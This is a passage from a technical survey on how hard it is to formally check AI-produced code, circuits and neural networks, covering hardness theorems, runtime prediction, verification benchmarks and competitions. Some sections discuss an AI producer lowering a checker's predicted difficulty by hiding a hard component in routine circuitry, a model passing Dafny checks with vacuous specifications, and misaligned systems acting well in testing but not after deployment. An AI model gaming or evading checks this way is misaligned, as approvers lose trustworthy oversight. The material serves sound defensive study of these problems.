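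The original weights and biases lie between −1 and 1, and each receives independent noise with a standard deviation of 2^(−11), or about 0.0005. Suppose a checker always answers correctly and runs in expected polynomial time on the noisy version of every original network. Soltanalian proves that randomized polynomial-time programs could then solve every problem in NP with only a small chance of error. Most theorists consider this very unlikely.

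The proof turns a 3-SAT formula with m clauses into a network with four units per clause. Three units add 1/3 for each true literal, and the fourth subtracts everything beyond the first 1/3, so each clause contributes 1/3 if it is true and 0 if it is false. Inputs between 0 and 1 can't raise the maximum, because rounding them to 0 or 1 never lowers the output. The network's maximum output is therefore a third of the most clauses that any assignment can satisfy.

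A theorem by Johan Håstad implies that it is NP-hard to distinguish satisfiable formulas from those in which every assignment leaves at least a tenth of the clauses false. The largest output is m/3 for a satisfiable formula and at most 0.3m for the others. If the threshold is halfway between these values, the largest output is at least m/60 (about 0.017m) away from it. The noise in all the weights and biases together can shift the output by at most about 0.009m on average, and much larger shifts are very rare. The noise therefore changes the correct answer with a probability of at most e^(−m/8), and a fast checker for the noisy network would solve the original problem.

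This technical report has a single author, who acknowledges using language models substantially for the proof and the writing, but the central calculation is short enough to check by hand. It shows that a network can be hard to verify even if its weights don't line up exactly. The noise doesn't change the answer in these networks, and finding that answer remains hard.

The proof depends on a margin that grows with the network. Soltanalian illustrates this with networks of up to 128 copies of a small block. When every block contributed to the margin, the proof's guarantee held in half the trials at a noise level of about 0.001, whatever the network's size. When only one block contained the flaw, that level fell from about 0.001 for one block to under 0.00001 for 128. The theorem therefore doesn't cover a large network with a single rare flaw, and noise could well remove the flaw or create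 another.

The theorem also concerns networks that an adversary designed, so it doesn't predict how long a checker takes on networks trained on real data. It doesn't rule out fast methods for special kinds of network, such as those with a small fixed number of inputs.

Noise can help with a different task, learning a network's weights from examples of its inputs and outputs. *Efficient Algorithms for Learning Depth-2 Neural Networks with General ReLU Activations* (2021) shows that a program can do this in polynomial time for networks with one layer of ReLU units, after slight random changes to the weights and under certain limits on the number of units. But an approver who already has the weights doesn't need to learn them, and still has to rule out every input that would cause a failure.

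## Can the difficulty of a check be predicted?

Theorems about random formulas and noise concern whole classes of instances, but an approver usually wants to know how long one particular check will take. An approver who records some measurable features of earlier formulas, and how long a solver took on each, can use a statistical model called an empirical hardness model to estimate the time for the next one. On formulas from familiar sources, the best models are typically off by a factor of about three or less. They are much less reliable on formulas from new sources, which include AI producers.

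### How to build a model

The method began with auctions in which people bid on bundles of goods. The auctioneer has to find the set of non-overlapping bids that brings in the most money, which is an NP-hard problem. In 2002 Leyton-Brown, Nudelman and Shoham generated such auctions in nine widely used ways and solved them with CPLEX, a commercial optimization program (*Learning the Empirical Hardness of Optimization Problems*). They then used regression to relate CPLEX's performance to features that can be measured on any auction, however it was generated.

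The same steps work for SAT:

1. Collect formulas like those the solver will have to handle.
2. Compute features of each formula that take much less time than solving it.
3. Run the solver on each formula, with a time limit, and record the time.
4. Fit a function that predicts the logarithm of the time from the features.

The logarithm matters because solving times range from hundredths of a second to hours, and a few long runs would otherwise dominate the fit. With base-10 logarithms, an error of 1 means the prediction is off by a factor of ten.

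In *Algorithm Runtime Prediction* (2012), Hutter, Xu and colleagues compared the main ways of predicting running time, using 11 algorithms and 35 sets of instances. For SAT, they computed 138 features. Some are simple counts, such as the number of variables and clauses. Others describe the formula's graph, such as how many clauses a typical variable appears in. The more unusual ones come from short trial runs. For example, they ran a CDCL solver for two seconds and recorded how many clauses it learned and how long they were.

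The simplest model they tested is ridge regression, which predicts

log10(time) = w0 + w1·z1 + w2·z2 + … + wm·zm

where the z's are features, or products of features, and the w's are weights. It chooses the weights that make the squared errors small, with a small penalty for large weights.

A random forest averages the predictions of several decision trees, ten in this study. Each tree uses a series of yes-or-no questions, such as whether a formula has fewer than four clauses per variable, to place the formula in a small group of past formulas. The tree's prediction is the average log time for that group. Random forests gave the best predictions on every set of SAT formulas.

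The errors below are for random forests that predict MiniSat's running time, with a limit of one hour per formula. Hutter and colleagues divided each set of formulas into ten parts and tested a model on each part after fitting it to the other nine.

| Formulas | Typical error in log10(time) | As a factor |
|---|---|---|
| random | 0.37 | 2.3 |
| handmade puzzles and mathematics | 0.51 | 3.2 |
| industrial | 0.52 | 3.3 |
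| hardware verification | 0.19 | 1.5 |
| software verification | 0.08 | 1.2 |

MiniSat's times on a mixture of the first three kinds varied by a factor of almost a million, so an error of about a factor of three is small. The figure for software verification is less impressive than it looks, because MiniSat never needed more than about five seconds on those formulas. Another solver, CryptoMiniSat, averaged 486 seconds on the same set, and the prediction error was 0.51. An approver who changes solvers therefore has to fit a new model.

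### Which features matter?

For random formulas, predictions based only on the number of variables and clauses had an error of 0.82. Adding other features that are quick to compute reduced the error to 0.38, almost as good as using all 138 features. For unsatisfiable random 3-SAT, Hutter and colleagues single out one of these quick features, an estimate of the search tree's size based on an idea of Donald Knuth's. A program makes random guesses until it reaches a contradiction. If this usually takes about 30 guesses, a full search would have to cover roughly 2^30 branches.

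On industrial formulas, size is an even poorer guide, and the better features take longer to compute:

| Features used | Typical error | Average time to compute |
|---|---|---|
| number of variables and clauses | 0.94 | almost none |
| all cheap features, including most trial runs | 0.57 | 24 seconds |
| cheap and moderately expensive features | 0.55 | 85 seconds |
| all 138 features | 0.52 | 231 seconds |

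The features that are quick to compute predict the most for the time they take. For at least one industrial formula, computing the full set took about 6,000 seconds, longer than the hour allowed for solving it.

### Choosing a solver

The best-known use of these models is SATzilla, a program that chooses which SAT solver to run on each formula. The choice matters because solvers have different strengths. In *SATzilla*, Xu, Hutter and colleagues (2011) report that a solver called Kcnfs06 settled 81% of their random formulas but only 13% of the industrial ones, while Eureka settled 40% of the random formulas and 84% of the industrial ones. These percentages leave out formulas that none of their seven solvers could settle.

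SATzilla first runs one or two solvers for a few seconds, which is enough to solve many easy formulas. If they fail, it computes 48 features of the formula, predicts how long each of its solvers would take, and runs the one with the shortest predicted time. If that solver crashes, SATzilla runs the next best. If the features take more than 60 seconds to compute, as they did for 19% of industrial formulas, it skips the prediction and runs a fixed backup solver.

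SATzilla won three gold medals, one silver and one bronze at the 2007 SAT Competition. In the researchers' own tests, it settled 20% more random formulas and 9% more industrial ones than the best of its component solvers.

Choosing a solver is easier than predicting how long it will take. If one solver needs a second and another needs a thousand, predictions that are off by a factor of ten are still good enough to choose the faster one. Hutter and colleagues say that SATzilla won its medals with ridge regressions that were accurate only to within about a factor of ten. An approver who has to set a time budget needs more accurate predictions.

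Xu and colleagues also discarded the formulas, about 32% of the total, that no solver settled within 1,200 seconds. This makes sense for choosing among solvers, since no choice would have helped. But an approver can't discard those cases, because they are the timeouts that the approver most wants to predict.

SATzilla also estimates whether a formula is satisfiable, to improve its time predictions. The estimate was right for 94% of random formulas and 92% of industrial ones, but only 70% of handmade ones. Of the handmade formulas it classified as unsatisfiable, 18% were satisfiable, and anyone relying on the estimate for approval would have wrongly approved them.

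### Do the theoretical explanations predict anything?

SATzilla's features only have to predict well, even if no one can explain why they do. Zulkoski, Martins and colleagues (2017), in *Relating Complexity-theoretic Parameters with SAT Solver Performance*, instead tested properties that theorists had proposed to explain why some formulas are easy, such as treewidth, community structure and backdoors. They used about 7,000 formulas and fitted ridge regressions to the logarithm of the solving time of MapleCOMSPS, which won the main track of the 2016 SAT Competition.

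They report adjusted R², which is roughly the share of the variation in log time that the regression accounts for. A value of 1 means perfect prediction, and 0 means the regression doesn't help predict the time. "Application" formulas come from many industrial sources, while "Agile" formulas all come from SAGE, a tool that tests programs by generating inputs for them.

| Properties in the regression | Application | Agile |
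|---|---|---|
| variables, clauses and their ratio | 0.03 | 0.84 |
| variables, clauses and communities | 0.06 | 0.86 |
| variables, clauses and treewidth | 0.05 | 0.91 |
| variables, clauses and LSR backdoors | 0.14 | 0.87 |
| best combination of five properties | 0.29 | 0.93 |

The rows aren't strictly comparable, because the researchers couldn't compute every property for every formula. Still, size alone predicts most of the variation in log time when all the formulas come from one tool, while even the best combination of properties leaves most of it unexplained when they come from many sources. An R² of 0.93 reduces the typical error by about 74% compared with always guessing the average log time, but an R² of 0.29 reduces it by only about 16%.

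The 0.29 also makes difficulty look somewhat more predictable than it is. It is the best result from all combinations of five properties, and it covers only the 420 of 1,238 application formulas for which the researchers had complete data.

The best combination for application formulas includes LSR backdoors, which Zulkoski and colleagues introduced. An LSR backdoor is a set of variables that are the only ones a solver needs to guess if it learns clauses and restarts its search at suitable moments. To find one, the researchers ran a solver until it settled the formula, then traced which variables its useful learned clauses depended on. A backdoor found this way may help explain why a run was fast, but it can't be used to predict a fast run, because the check is already finished.

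Running the solver for two seconds is therefore more useful to an approver than most of the theory. The Agile results are still encouraging. An approver who receives one kind of artifact from one producer and always translates it with the same tool might be able to predict checking times from very simple features.

### From a prediction to a probability

Suppose an approver has a budget of one hour, or 3,600 seconds, per check. The model predicts a log time of μ with a typical error of s. If the errors follow a bell curve, the probability of finishing in time is

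P = Φ( (log10(3600) − μ) / s )

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. For example, suppose the model predicts ten minutes, so μ is log10(600), or 2.78. The logarithm of the budget is 3.56, which is 0.78 higher. With the industrial error of 0.52, the budget lies 1.5 typical errors above the prediction, and Φ(1.5) is about 93%.

| Predicted time | Chance of finishing in an hour, all features (s = 0.52) | Chance of finishing in an hour, size only (s = 0.94) |
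|---|---|---|
| 100 seconds | 99.9% | 95% |
| 10 minutes | 93% | 80% |
| 30 minutes | 72% | 63% |
| 1 hour | 50% | 50% |
| 10 hours | 3% | 14% |

A less accurate model moves every probability closer to 50%. If the model uses only size, even a check predicted to take 100 seconds would time out about once in 20 tries. The most extreme probabilities may be too extreme, because a few real predictions are badly wrong. A calculated 99.9% could easily be 99% or less.

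The time limit used in training is a more serious problem. Hutter and colleagues stopped any run that reached an hour and recorded its time as one hour. A forest only averages the times in its training data, so it cannot predict more than an hour. If it predicts almost an hour, nearly all the similar formulas in that data timed out, and the chance of finishing is close to zero, not the 50% in the table.

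The table therefore assumes that the model's builder let the training runs continue well past the approver's budget, or corrected for the ones that were stopped early. Xu and colleagues correct for these with a method from survival analysis, the statistics of lifespans. They first fit a model as if the stopped runs had finished at the limit. Then they replace each of those times with the model's estimate of how long the run would have lasted, given that it passed the limit, and refit the model. They repeat this until the estimates settle.

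The approver can also use these probabilities to judge whole batches. Suppose a new AI system submits 1,000 circuits, each with a predicted time of ten minutes. The approver should expect about 67 timeouts and, if the prediction errors are independent, rarely more than 90. If 200 checks time out, the new circuits are harder than earlier ones with the same features, and the approver should stop relying on the model's predictions for this system. The approver can also spot an unusual batch before running any checks, if its predicted times are much longer than usual.

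### Formulas unlike the training data

*Understanding the Empirical Hardness of NP-Complete Problems* (Leyton-Brown, Hoos and colleagues) claims that statistical methods can characterize running times "with high levels of confidence". This is fair for new formulas from familiar sources. It is much less clear whether the claim holds for unfamiliar sources, and the usual tests don't settle the question.

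When researchers split a set of formulas at random, similar formulas can end up in both the training and test sets. The 2007 competition grouped its formulas into series, typically of 5 to 40 similar ones. A model can do well on one formula in a series because it was fitted to others in that series. Xu and colleagues also kept duplicates in their data when a formula had appeared in several competitions. A stricter test would use whole series, or whole sources, that were left out of training.

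In one test, SATzilla's training did transfer to newer formulas to some extent. A version trained only on industrial formulas from before 2007 solved 87% of the formulas in a simulation of that year's industrial category, while the best actual medalist solved 82%. But people with similar jobs and tools wrote both sets of formulas, and choosing a solver doesn't require accurate predictions of solving times.

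Learning theory has a similar limit. *A PAC Approach to Application-Specific Algorithm Selection* (2015) shows how to fit hardness models into the theory of PAC ("probably approximately correct") learning. PAC guarantees apply to new cases drawn from the same distribution as the training data, so they don't cover a change of producer.

How a model fails on strange formulas depends on its type. On one very mixed set of optimization problems in the study by Hutter and colleagues, a ridge regression had an error of 270 million in log10(time) because its predictions for a few instances were absurd. A predicted time with millions of digits is obviously wrong. A random forest's error on the same set was only 0.64, but a forest always predicts a time within the range of its training data, so its wrong predictions still look reasonable.

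Random forests provide a partial warning that a prediction may be wrong. Hutter and colleagues calculate each prediction's uncertainty from how much the trees disagree and how much solving times vary within each group of past formulas. The uncertainty grows as a formula's features become less like those in the data. It can't be used to identify a formula that has ordinary features but is unusually hard.

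The scrambled formulas of Zhang and colleagues, for example, took much longer to solve than the originals, but scrambling doesn't change the number of variables or clauses, or which variables appear together. A model that used only size and graph features would therefore have predicted the same time for both versions. Features from trial runs might have revealed the difference. The experiment didn't include a hardness model.

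A problem in an ordinary format can also be hard. A feature model lists a product's options and the rules about which ones can go together. The feature models that companies use are easy for SAT solvers, but *SAT-based Analysis of Large Real-world Feature Models is Easy* (2015) describes how to build small ones that are very hard, by using a random 3-SAT formula near the satisfiability threshold as the rules. The hard models could be distinguished by their relatively few unrestricted variables. However, a predictor of difficulty fitted only to real products would have had no basis for giving this statistic much weight.

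### Could neural networks do better?

A graph neural network can work directly on a formula's graph. Each point in the graph has a list of numbers, which the network repeatedly updates from the neighboring points' numbers using a rule learned in training. This could replace the features that experts choose by hand.

Stoll, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *GraphBench*, provide three sets of SAT formulas for training and testing such networks. They believe the sets together form the largest collection for this purpose. The two tasks are to predict a solver's running time and to pick the fastest solver. The researchers say these are difficult because solving times vary by chance from run to run, and because a network has to capture both local details and the overall structure of very large graphs.

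The size of the formula may be the bigger obstacle for an approver. *Neural Approaches to SAT Solving* (2025) studies neural networks for solving formulas, and reports that its network can't handle formulas with millions of variables, as ordinary solvers can. Predicting how long a check will take is a different task, but a network that reads the whole formula to do so faces the same problem.

Researchers have also started to test these networks on unfamiliar structures. *Structure based SAT dataset for analysing GNN generalisation* (2025) sets up tests on larger formulas of the same kind, on formulas of the same kind with a different structure, and on formulas of different kinds. The networks in these tests predict whether a formula is satisfiable, not how long a solver will take. An approver would want the same kind of tests for predictions of running time, with all formulas from one AI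 producer left out of training.

### What if the producer wants to look easy?

The formulas discussed so far were unfamiliar by accident, but a producer could also learn what affects the model's predictions. Hutter and colleagues mention that researchers already use hardness models to adjust the settings of formula generators so that they produce hard test instances. A producer can use the same kind of search to find formulas with low predicted difficulty.

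Suppose an approver favors artifacts with short predicted checking times, and a company trains its AI system on the approver's decisions. Training will then encourage anything that lowers the prediction. Some changes, such as dividing a circuit into independent blocks, would be welcome because they make the check easier. Others would lower the prediction without making the check easier. For example, the system could place a small, hard component inside a large amount of routine circuitry, so that the average features look normal but the solver still has to deal with the hard component.

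Some features are harder to manipulate than others. Hutter and colleagues simplify each formula before measuring it, which would remove the crudest padding. The producer would also have to make the first two seconds of a trial run look easy. That may be possible if the solver starts with the routine part, but it is harder than changing the ratio of clauses to variables. An approver who wants artifacts that are easy to check can avoid this particular problem by rewarding measured rather than predicted checking time.

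No general test can determine from a producer's code whether its formulas will stay easy to check, so an approver should compare predicted and actual checking times for each producer and refit the model when the two diverge. If the approver runs every check, a wrong prediction wastes computing time but causes no false approvals. An approver who skips a check because the model predicts it would be easy risks a false approval, since a short predicted time is not evidence that the artifact has no flaw.

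## Are AI-produced artifacts easy or hard to check?

An approver can predict checking times only from records of earlier checks, and few exist for AI-produced artifacts. Published studies cover short programs, tiny circuits and a fairly wide range of neural networks. In the two sets of results that count every outcome, checkers settled 79% of a model's rewritten loops and 95% of the questions about neural networks. Most other figures instead measure how often an AI system wrote a program that a checker accepted.

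### Reasons to expect either

Language models learn to program from code that people wrote, so their programs may share the structure that helps solvers check human designs. *ESBMC* (2026), a survey of work on a model checker for C programs, reports that model-written code has the same kinds of flaws as human code, such as buffer overflows and misused pointers. But code with the same kinds of flaws could still be structured differently.

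There is more reason to worry that outputs will be hard to check when an AI searches for fast or compact designs. A checker that compares an optimized circuit with the original relies on internal points where the two still agree. Optimizing for speed or size doesn't reward keeping those points, and the best designs may lack them.

Volume is a different problem, since having more artifacts doesn't make any single check harder. *The FormAI Dataset* (2023) ran ESBMC on 112,000 AI-written C programs, with a limit of 30 seconds each. At that limit, checking them all takes at most 39 days on one processor, or about nine hours on a hundred. With a limit of an hour per program, a hundred processors could need up to 47 days. An approver who receives many artifacts will therefore be tempted to make each check shallower. The FormAI checks were already shallow, because ESBMC followed each loop for only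 one pass.

The FormAI programs also exposed seven bugs in ESBMC itself, and others in the CBMC model checker and the Clang compiler. This suggests that the programs contained combinations the tools' developers hadn't tested, though any large and varied collection might have exposed bugs too.

### Loops rewritten for speed

The most complete record for code comes from *LLM-Vectorizer* (Taneja, Laird and colleagues, 2024), which asked GPT-4 to speed up 149 short C loops by rewriting them so that each pass handles several array elements, typically eight. The researchers requested up to 100 rewrites per loop and compared them with the original on random inputs. For 24 loops, every rewrite failed. The other 125 loops went to Alive2, a tool that translates both versions into formulas and uses a solver to look for an input on which they differ.

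| Step | Loops | Proved | Refuted | Inconclusive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| random tests | 149 | 0 | 24 | 125 |
| Alive2, standard use | 125 | 26 | 17 | 82 |
| Alive2, simpler unrolling | 82 | 28 | 18 | 36 |
| Alive2, one array element at a time | 36 | 3 | 2 | 31 |
| all steps together | 149 | 57 (38%) | 61 (41%) | 31 (21%) |

In standard use, Alive2 gave no answer for two-thirds of the loops it received. It settled 46 more after the researchers removed unnecessary end-of-loop tests. Eight passes of the original loop match one pass of the new one, and the researchers had already assumed that the total number of passes is a multiple of eight. The original therefore can't stop partway through a group of eight, so they wrote out the eight copies without testing for the end of the loop between them. Where each array element depended only on elements at the same position, they settled another five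 loops by asking a separate, smaller question about each element.

Much of the difficulty came from the translation into formulas rather than from anything GPT-4 did, because the rewrites and the solver were the same throughout. The share of timeouts is also lower than 21%, since "inconclusive" includes checks that ran out of memory and code with instructions that Alive2 doesn't support. Each proof covers only a single pass of the new loop and assumes that the arrays don't overlap in memory.

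Alive2 found flaws in 37 of the 125 rewrites that had passed the random tests. In one, the original loop reads the array c only when another value is zero or negative, but the rewrite reads c every time, so it can access memory that the original would not. Random tests missed this because the extra read often has no visible effect.

These counts allow a rough test of Paul Beame's remark that difficulty is a hint of a bug. Alive2 settled 43 loops in standard use, and 17 of them (40%) were flawed. It settled another 51 only after the researchers simplified the question, and 20 of those (39%) were flawed. An inconclusive first result was therefore not a sign of a flaw here, although the numbers are small and nobody knows how many of the remaining 31 rewrites are correct.

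GPT-4 dates from 2023, and current models would probably make fewer mistakes, but we can't infer from that whether their rewrites would be easier to check.

### When the model also has to write the proof

Many recent studies use Dafny, a programming language with a built-in checker. The programmer writes an "ensures" clause stating what must be true when a function finishes, and Dafny turns the program and the clause into formulas for a solver called Z3. If the function contains a loop, the programmer usually has to supply an inductive invariant as well. For example, if a total starts at 0, a loop adds 2 to it on each of n passes, and the ensures clause requires a final total of 2n, a suitable invariant is "after i passes, the total is 2i". Without the invariant, Dafny has almost no information about the total when the loop ends, so it rejects the program even though the program is correct.

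A failed attempt can therefore mean that the program is wrong, that it is correct but lacks an invariant, or that nothing is missing and the solver ran out of time. Only the last is a timeout on a finished artifact, and most benchmarks don't count it separately.

In *A benchmark for vericoding*, Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues (2025) gave nine language models formal specifications and asked for programs with proofs. Each model usually had five attempts per task and saw the checker's error messages between attempts. Verus is a checker for Rust programs, while Lean requires proofs to be written out in much more detail.

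| Language | Tasks | Best single model | At least one of nine models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dafny | 2,334 | 67.5% | 82.2% |
| Verus | 2,166 | 30.9% | 44.3% |
| Lean | 2,361 | 17.9% | 26.8% |

The table counts the remaining tasks only as failures, so it doesn't show how many artifacts the checkers refuted or how often they timed out. Bursuc and colleagues found that the models wrote programs easily but struggled with the proofs. The low figure for Lean therefore mostly measures how well 2025 models could write Lean proofs.

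The same study includes a task that is closer to checking finished artifacts. In DafnyBench, a collection of 782 existing programs, the model receives a program and its specification and only has to add invariants and other hints. The best single model succeeded on 89% of the programs, and at least one model succeeded on about 97%. The best result in June 2024 was 68%. The models also had to write the program for 443 specifications from the same collection, and at least one model succeeded on 72% of those. The two sets of tasks aren't identical, but the gap suggests that many vericoding failures happen before there is a provable program to check.

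Newer models still have this problem on harder tasks. *AlgoVeri* (2026) tests models on classical algorithms, including those for graphs and advanced data structures. With eight rounds of repair, GPT-5.3 Codex succeeded on 43% of the tasks in Dafny and 12% in both Verus and Lean. These are again only success rates.

*SkillForge* (2026) reports a "verification rate" that does not separate timeouts from other failures. It uses GPT-5.5 to write Dafny programs, with a limit of 30 seconds per call to the checker and five rounds of repair. The rate is the share of tasks for which the final program passes, so a correct program that takes 31 seconds to check lowers it as much as a wrong one. Dafny's messages distinguish a timeout from a failed proof, so researchers could report the two separately with almost no extra work.

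A high success rate can also mislead. In *Verified but Vacuous*, Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026) used Claude Opus 4.7 to reproduce an earlier method for generating Dafny programs. Dafny accepted 99.1% of the 1,640 programs written for a set of simple coding tasks, but 94.7% of the accepted programs had no ensures clause. For those, Dafny proved basic properties, such as that the program eventually stops, but didn't check whether the result was right. The model was following the example in the prompt, which had no ensures clause either.

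In the researchers' own method, every accepted program has to refer to a separately written specification. Even then, 11% to 15% of accepted programs failed hidden tests, probably mostly because the specification didn't capture what the task required. Bursuc and colleagues also inspected a sample of successes by hand and found that about 9% of the specifications were too weak and another 15% were poor translations. An approver who hears that a checker proved 99% of a model's programs correct should therefore ask which properties it proved.

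### Circuits

There is much less evidence on AI-designed circuits. The best-known example is from AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system in which language models repeatedly rewrite code and an automatic evaluator scores each version. In 2025 the company announced that AlphaEvolve had removed unnecessary bits from an arithmetic circuit for its TPU chips and that the change had passed verification. Such a check can therefore succeed, but we can't infer from one accepted change how often checks on others would time out.

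In *Veritas* (2025), a fine-tuned language model wrote logical formulas for adders and subtractors of two to four bits and for multiplexers, which pass on one of several inputs. The paper reports that all of them were equivalent to the reference formulas. But two four-bit numbers have only 256 combinations, so a truth table would have been enough to check the adders. Tests on circuits this small can't show whether AI designs are hard for solvers.

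When AlphaEvolve optimizes larger programs, there may be no formal check. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) uses it to speed up code that computes on encrypted data. A programmer reviews the best version before merging it into the library, because the paper considers automatic equivalence checking for this code an unsolved problem. Such code relies heavily on multiplication, which is often hard for SAT solvers. People are most likely to use an optimizer on heavily used arithmetic, so AI optimization may be concentrated where equivalence checks are weakest.

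The approver might do better by asking for the intermediate versions. If an optimizer reaches its final circuit through a hundred small changes, each version shares most of its internal points with the one before, and a checker can compare consecutive versions one pair at a time.

### Neural networks

People don't write the weights of a modern neural network by hand, so there is no human-made version to compare the network with. Its architecture and training method can vary, and both affect how hard it is to check.

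A typical check covers a region of inputs, such as every image that differs only slightly from a given photograph. The difficulty comes from the ReLU units, which replace negative sums with 0. If a unit's sum stays positive throughout the region, or stays negative, the unit behaves like a linear formula. If the sum can be either, the checker may have to consider both cases. With 300 such units there are 2^300 combinations, or about 2 × 10^90.

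Modern checkers try to settle most units by calculating bounds. Suppose a network takes one input x between −1 and 1 and adds the outputs of two units, ReLU(x) and ReLU(−x). The specification is that the total never exceeds 1.5. Each unit outputs at most 1, so the simplest bound on the total is 2, which is too high to prove the specification. The checker then splits the input range at 0. If x is at least 0, the second unit outputs 0, and if x is at most 0, the first unit outputs 0. The total is at most 1 in both cases, which proves the specification. With tighter bounds, a checker needs fewer splits, and the best tools differ mainly in how they calculate bounds and choose where to split.

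In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues proved that finding a flaw in a ReLU network is NP-complete, so proving there is none is coNP-hard. They also tested their method on ACAS Xu, a set of 45 networks, each with only 300 units, that advise aircraft on how to avoid collisions. Some checks took seconds, others took days, and a few never finished.

The tools have improved greatly since then. The International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP) has compared them every year since 2020. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report on the latest edition in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. In the previous edition, described by Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, three tools settled all 186 ACAS Xu checks with a limit of about two minutes per check.

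The winning tool, α,β-CROWN, proved 1,493 of the 2,699 properties in the main track (55%), refuted 1,082 (40%) and left 124 unsolved (5%). The unsolved share rises to 8% without safeNLP, a set of 1,080 properties of very small networks. The 124 unsolved properties include errors as well as timeouts, and all of them concern image classifiers.

Here are the winner's results on some of the sets, including three from a second track for less widely supported problems:

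| Networks | Parameters | Proved | Refuted | Unsolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| safeNLP (sentences) | 4,000 | 433 | 647 | 0 |
| ACAS Xu (aircraft) | 13,000 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Collins (aircraft maintenance) | 60,000–262,000 | 39 | 23 | 0 |
| TinyImageNet (images) | 3.6 million | 137 | 38 | 25 |
| CIFAR-100 (images) | 2.5–3.8 million | 100 | 29 | 71 |
| vision transformers (second track) | 68,000–76,000 | 125 | 0 | 75 |
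| traffic signs (second track) | 0.9–1.7 million | 0 | 43 | 2 |
| VGG-16 (images, second track) | 138 million | 17 | 1 | 0 |

Parameter count is a poor guide to how hard a network is to check. The tool completed every check on VGG-16, the largest network, but failed on more than a third of the checks on vision transformers with fewer than 80,000 parameters. Some of the VGG-16 checks let only a single pixel change, so most ReLU units stay either on or off. Transformers, the kind of network behind current language models, contain more complicated operations than ReLU.

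The unsolved shares would be lower on an unfiltered sample of images, because the CIFAR-100, TinyImageNet and transformer sets exclude checks that a simple method could already prove. For transformers, checks with flaws that a standard attack could find are also excluded.

Even so, these transformers are very small. Their designers limited them to two or three layers so that the tools might be able to verify them, and they classify only about 60% of ordinary test images correctly. Qwen3-235B, one of the language models tested in *AlgoVeri*, has 235 billion parameters, about 1,700 times as many as VGG-16 and three million times as many as the transformers in the contest. VNN-COMP is good evidence about small networks inside aircraft or control systems, but not about deployed language models.

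Another set in the contest includes networks that a program called Relusplitter has made harder to verify without changing their outputs. The program rewrites a network so that more of its units can switch between their two cases. On the set's mixture of original and rewritten networks, α,β-CROWN left 49 of 220 checks unsolved. A training method could also make a network harder to verify by accident, or easier to verify, as some methods are designed to do.

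The contest also includes 100 random 3-SAT formulas, with up to 100 variables, rewritten as networks. Three tools settled all of them. PyRAT, which came third overall, found solutions to all 50 satisfiable formulas but refuted only nine of the 50 unsatisfiable ones. SAT solvers can easily settle formulas of this size, so the translation into networks made them much harder for PyRAT.

Unlike the SAT Competition, VNN-COMP doesn't require evidence for a "no flaw" answer, and some of those answers are wrong. One set has 50 checks with planted flaws that ordinary search has trouble finding. The winner found all 50, but NeuralSAT, which came second overall, answered "no flaw" on 12 of them, and a tool called CORA did so on 18. On CIFAR-100, a tool called NNV reported proofs for 190 of the 200 checks, although α,β-CROWN had found flaws in 29, so at least 19 of NNV's claims conflict with a reported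 flaw. Rounding may explain some conflicts, because the same network can give slightly different outputs on different hardware. NNV includes a statistical method with only probabilistic guarantees, which probably explains its high count. Kaulen and colleagues name proofs for "no flaw" answers as a long-term goal. Until tools provide such proofs, an approver who relies on a single tool risks false approvals even when no check times out.

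### Outputs without a specification

Solver results apply only where someone has written down exactly what counts as a flaw. AI systems also produce plans, policy advice and research arguments, and most of these have no formal definition of a flaw. The hardness theorem doesn't apply in those cases either, because it covers only precisely defined problems.

People can sometimes formalize parts of such outputs. A checker can confirm that a schedule never puts two jobs on the same machine at once, but not that the project is worth doing. Someone could translate a mathematical proof in a research paper into Lean, which can check every step. People would still have to judge whether the formal statement matches the paper's claim, whether the experiments were well chosen, and what they show.

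The safeNLP networks show how narrow a specification for language can be. One of them detects when someone asks whether they are talking to a machine. A language model first turns each sentence into a list of 30 numbers, which the small network then classifies. The check covers every list within a box around several rewordings of the same sentence, but it doesn't cover the language model itself. The box may also contain lists that no real sentence produces, so some of the 647 flaws found on this set may not correspond to anything a user could type. A proof for one box also doesn't cover rewordings that fall outside it.

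### The comparison that is missing

These figures don't measure whether AI-made artifacts take longer to check than human-made ones. To find out, researchers could choose several hundred specifications and collect three artifacts for each: one by a human engineer, one by a model asked only for a correct solution, and one by a model that searched for the fastest solution. They would check all of them with the same checker, translation and time limit, and count proofs, flaws and timeouts separately.

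Researchers should report the full distribution of checking times, since the median can be low even when many checks time out. The checker should also work without invariants from the producer, as bounded model checkers and equivalence checkers do. Otherwise the experiment would partly measure the producer's skill at writing proofs.

If checking timed out on 5% of the human-made artifacts and 10% of the AI-made ones, about 430 artifacts from each group would be enough for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level.

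Some of the material for comparing human and AI programs already exists. Researchers have both the original programs and the models' attempts for the 443 DafnyBench specifications in the vericoding benchmark. But DafnyBench draws on programs that somebody had already verified, so a fair comparison would also need the human attempts that failed, as well as every AI attempt, not just the ones that passed. The result would apply only to the models tested, and a company that retrained its model to write faster code would have to repeat the experiment.

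## Can an adversarial producer find the checker's hard instances?

A fair comparison of how hard human and AI artifacts happen to be to check would tell an approver little about a producer that tries to make them hard. If P differs from NP, such a producer can in principle find formulas that defeat any polynomial-time checker, as long as it has the checker's code and more computing time than the checker. In practice, the producer can exhaust a checker in easier ways, and what it gains from them depends mostly on how the approver handles timeouts.

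### The argument for assuming the worst

*The Alignment Trap* (Yao, 2025) argues that the worst case is the right one to study for highly capable AI systems. Such systems are powerful optimizers, and if their goals conflict with ours, Yao writes, they will seek out and exploit edge cases, "effectively turning every deployment into a worst-case scenario". More capable systems are better at finding these cases, and they may also behave well in testing and misbehave only after deployment. Since a single failure could be catastrophic, Yao does not find good average performance very reassuring.

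This is a single-author preprint, and in June 2025 Yao described a formal check of its core theorems, in the proof language Lean, as still in progress. Yao lists four assumptions:

- The AI system is very flexible, so that on some large set of inputs it could produce any pattern of yes-or-no outputs.
- "Safe" means proven not to cause catastrophic harm on any possible input.
- The risk of catastrophe never falls when the error rate rises.
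- Society tolerates less and less error as systems become more capable.

The definition of "safe" already assumes that only the worst case counts, so the argument about optimizers has to justify that assumption. That argument in turn assumes that the system is misaligned and can find the bad cases.

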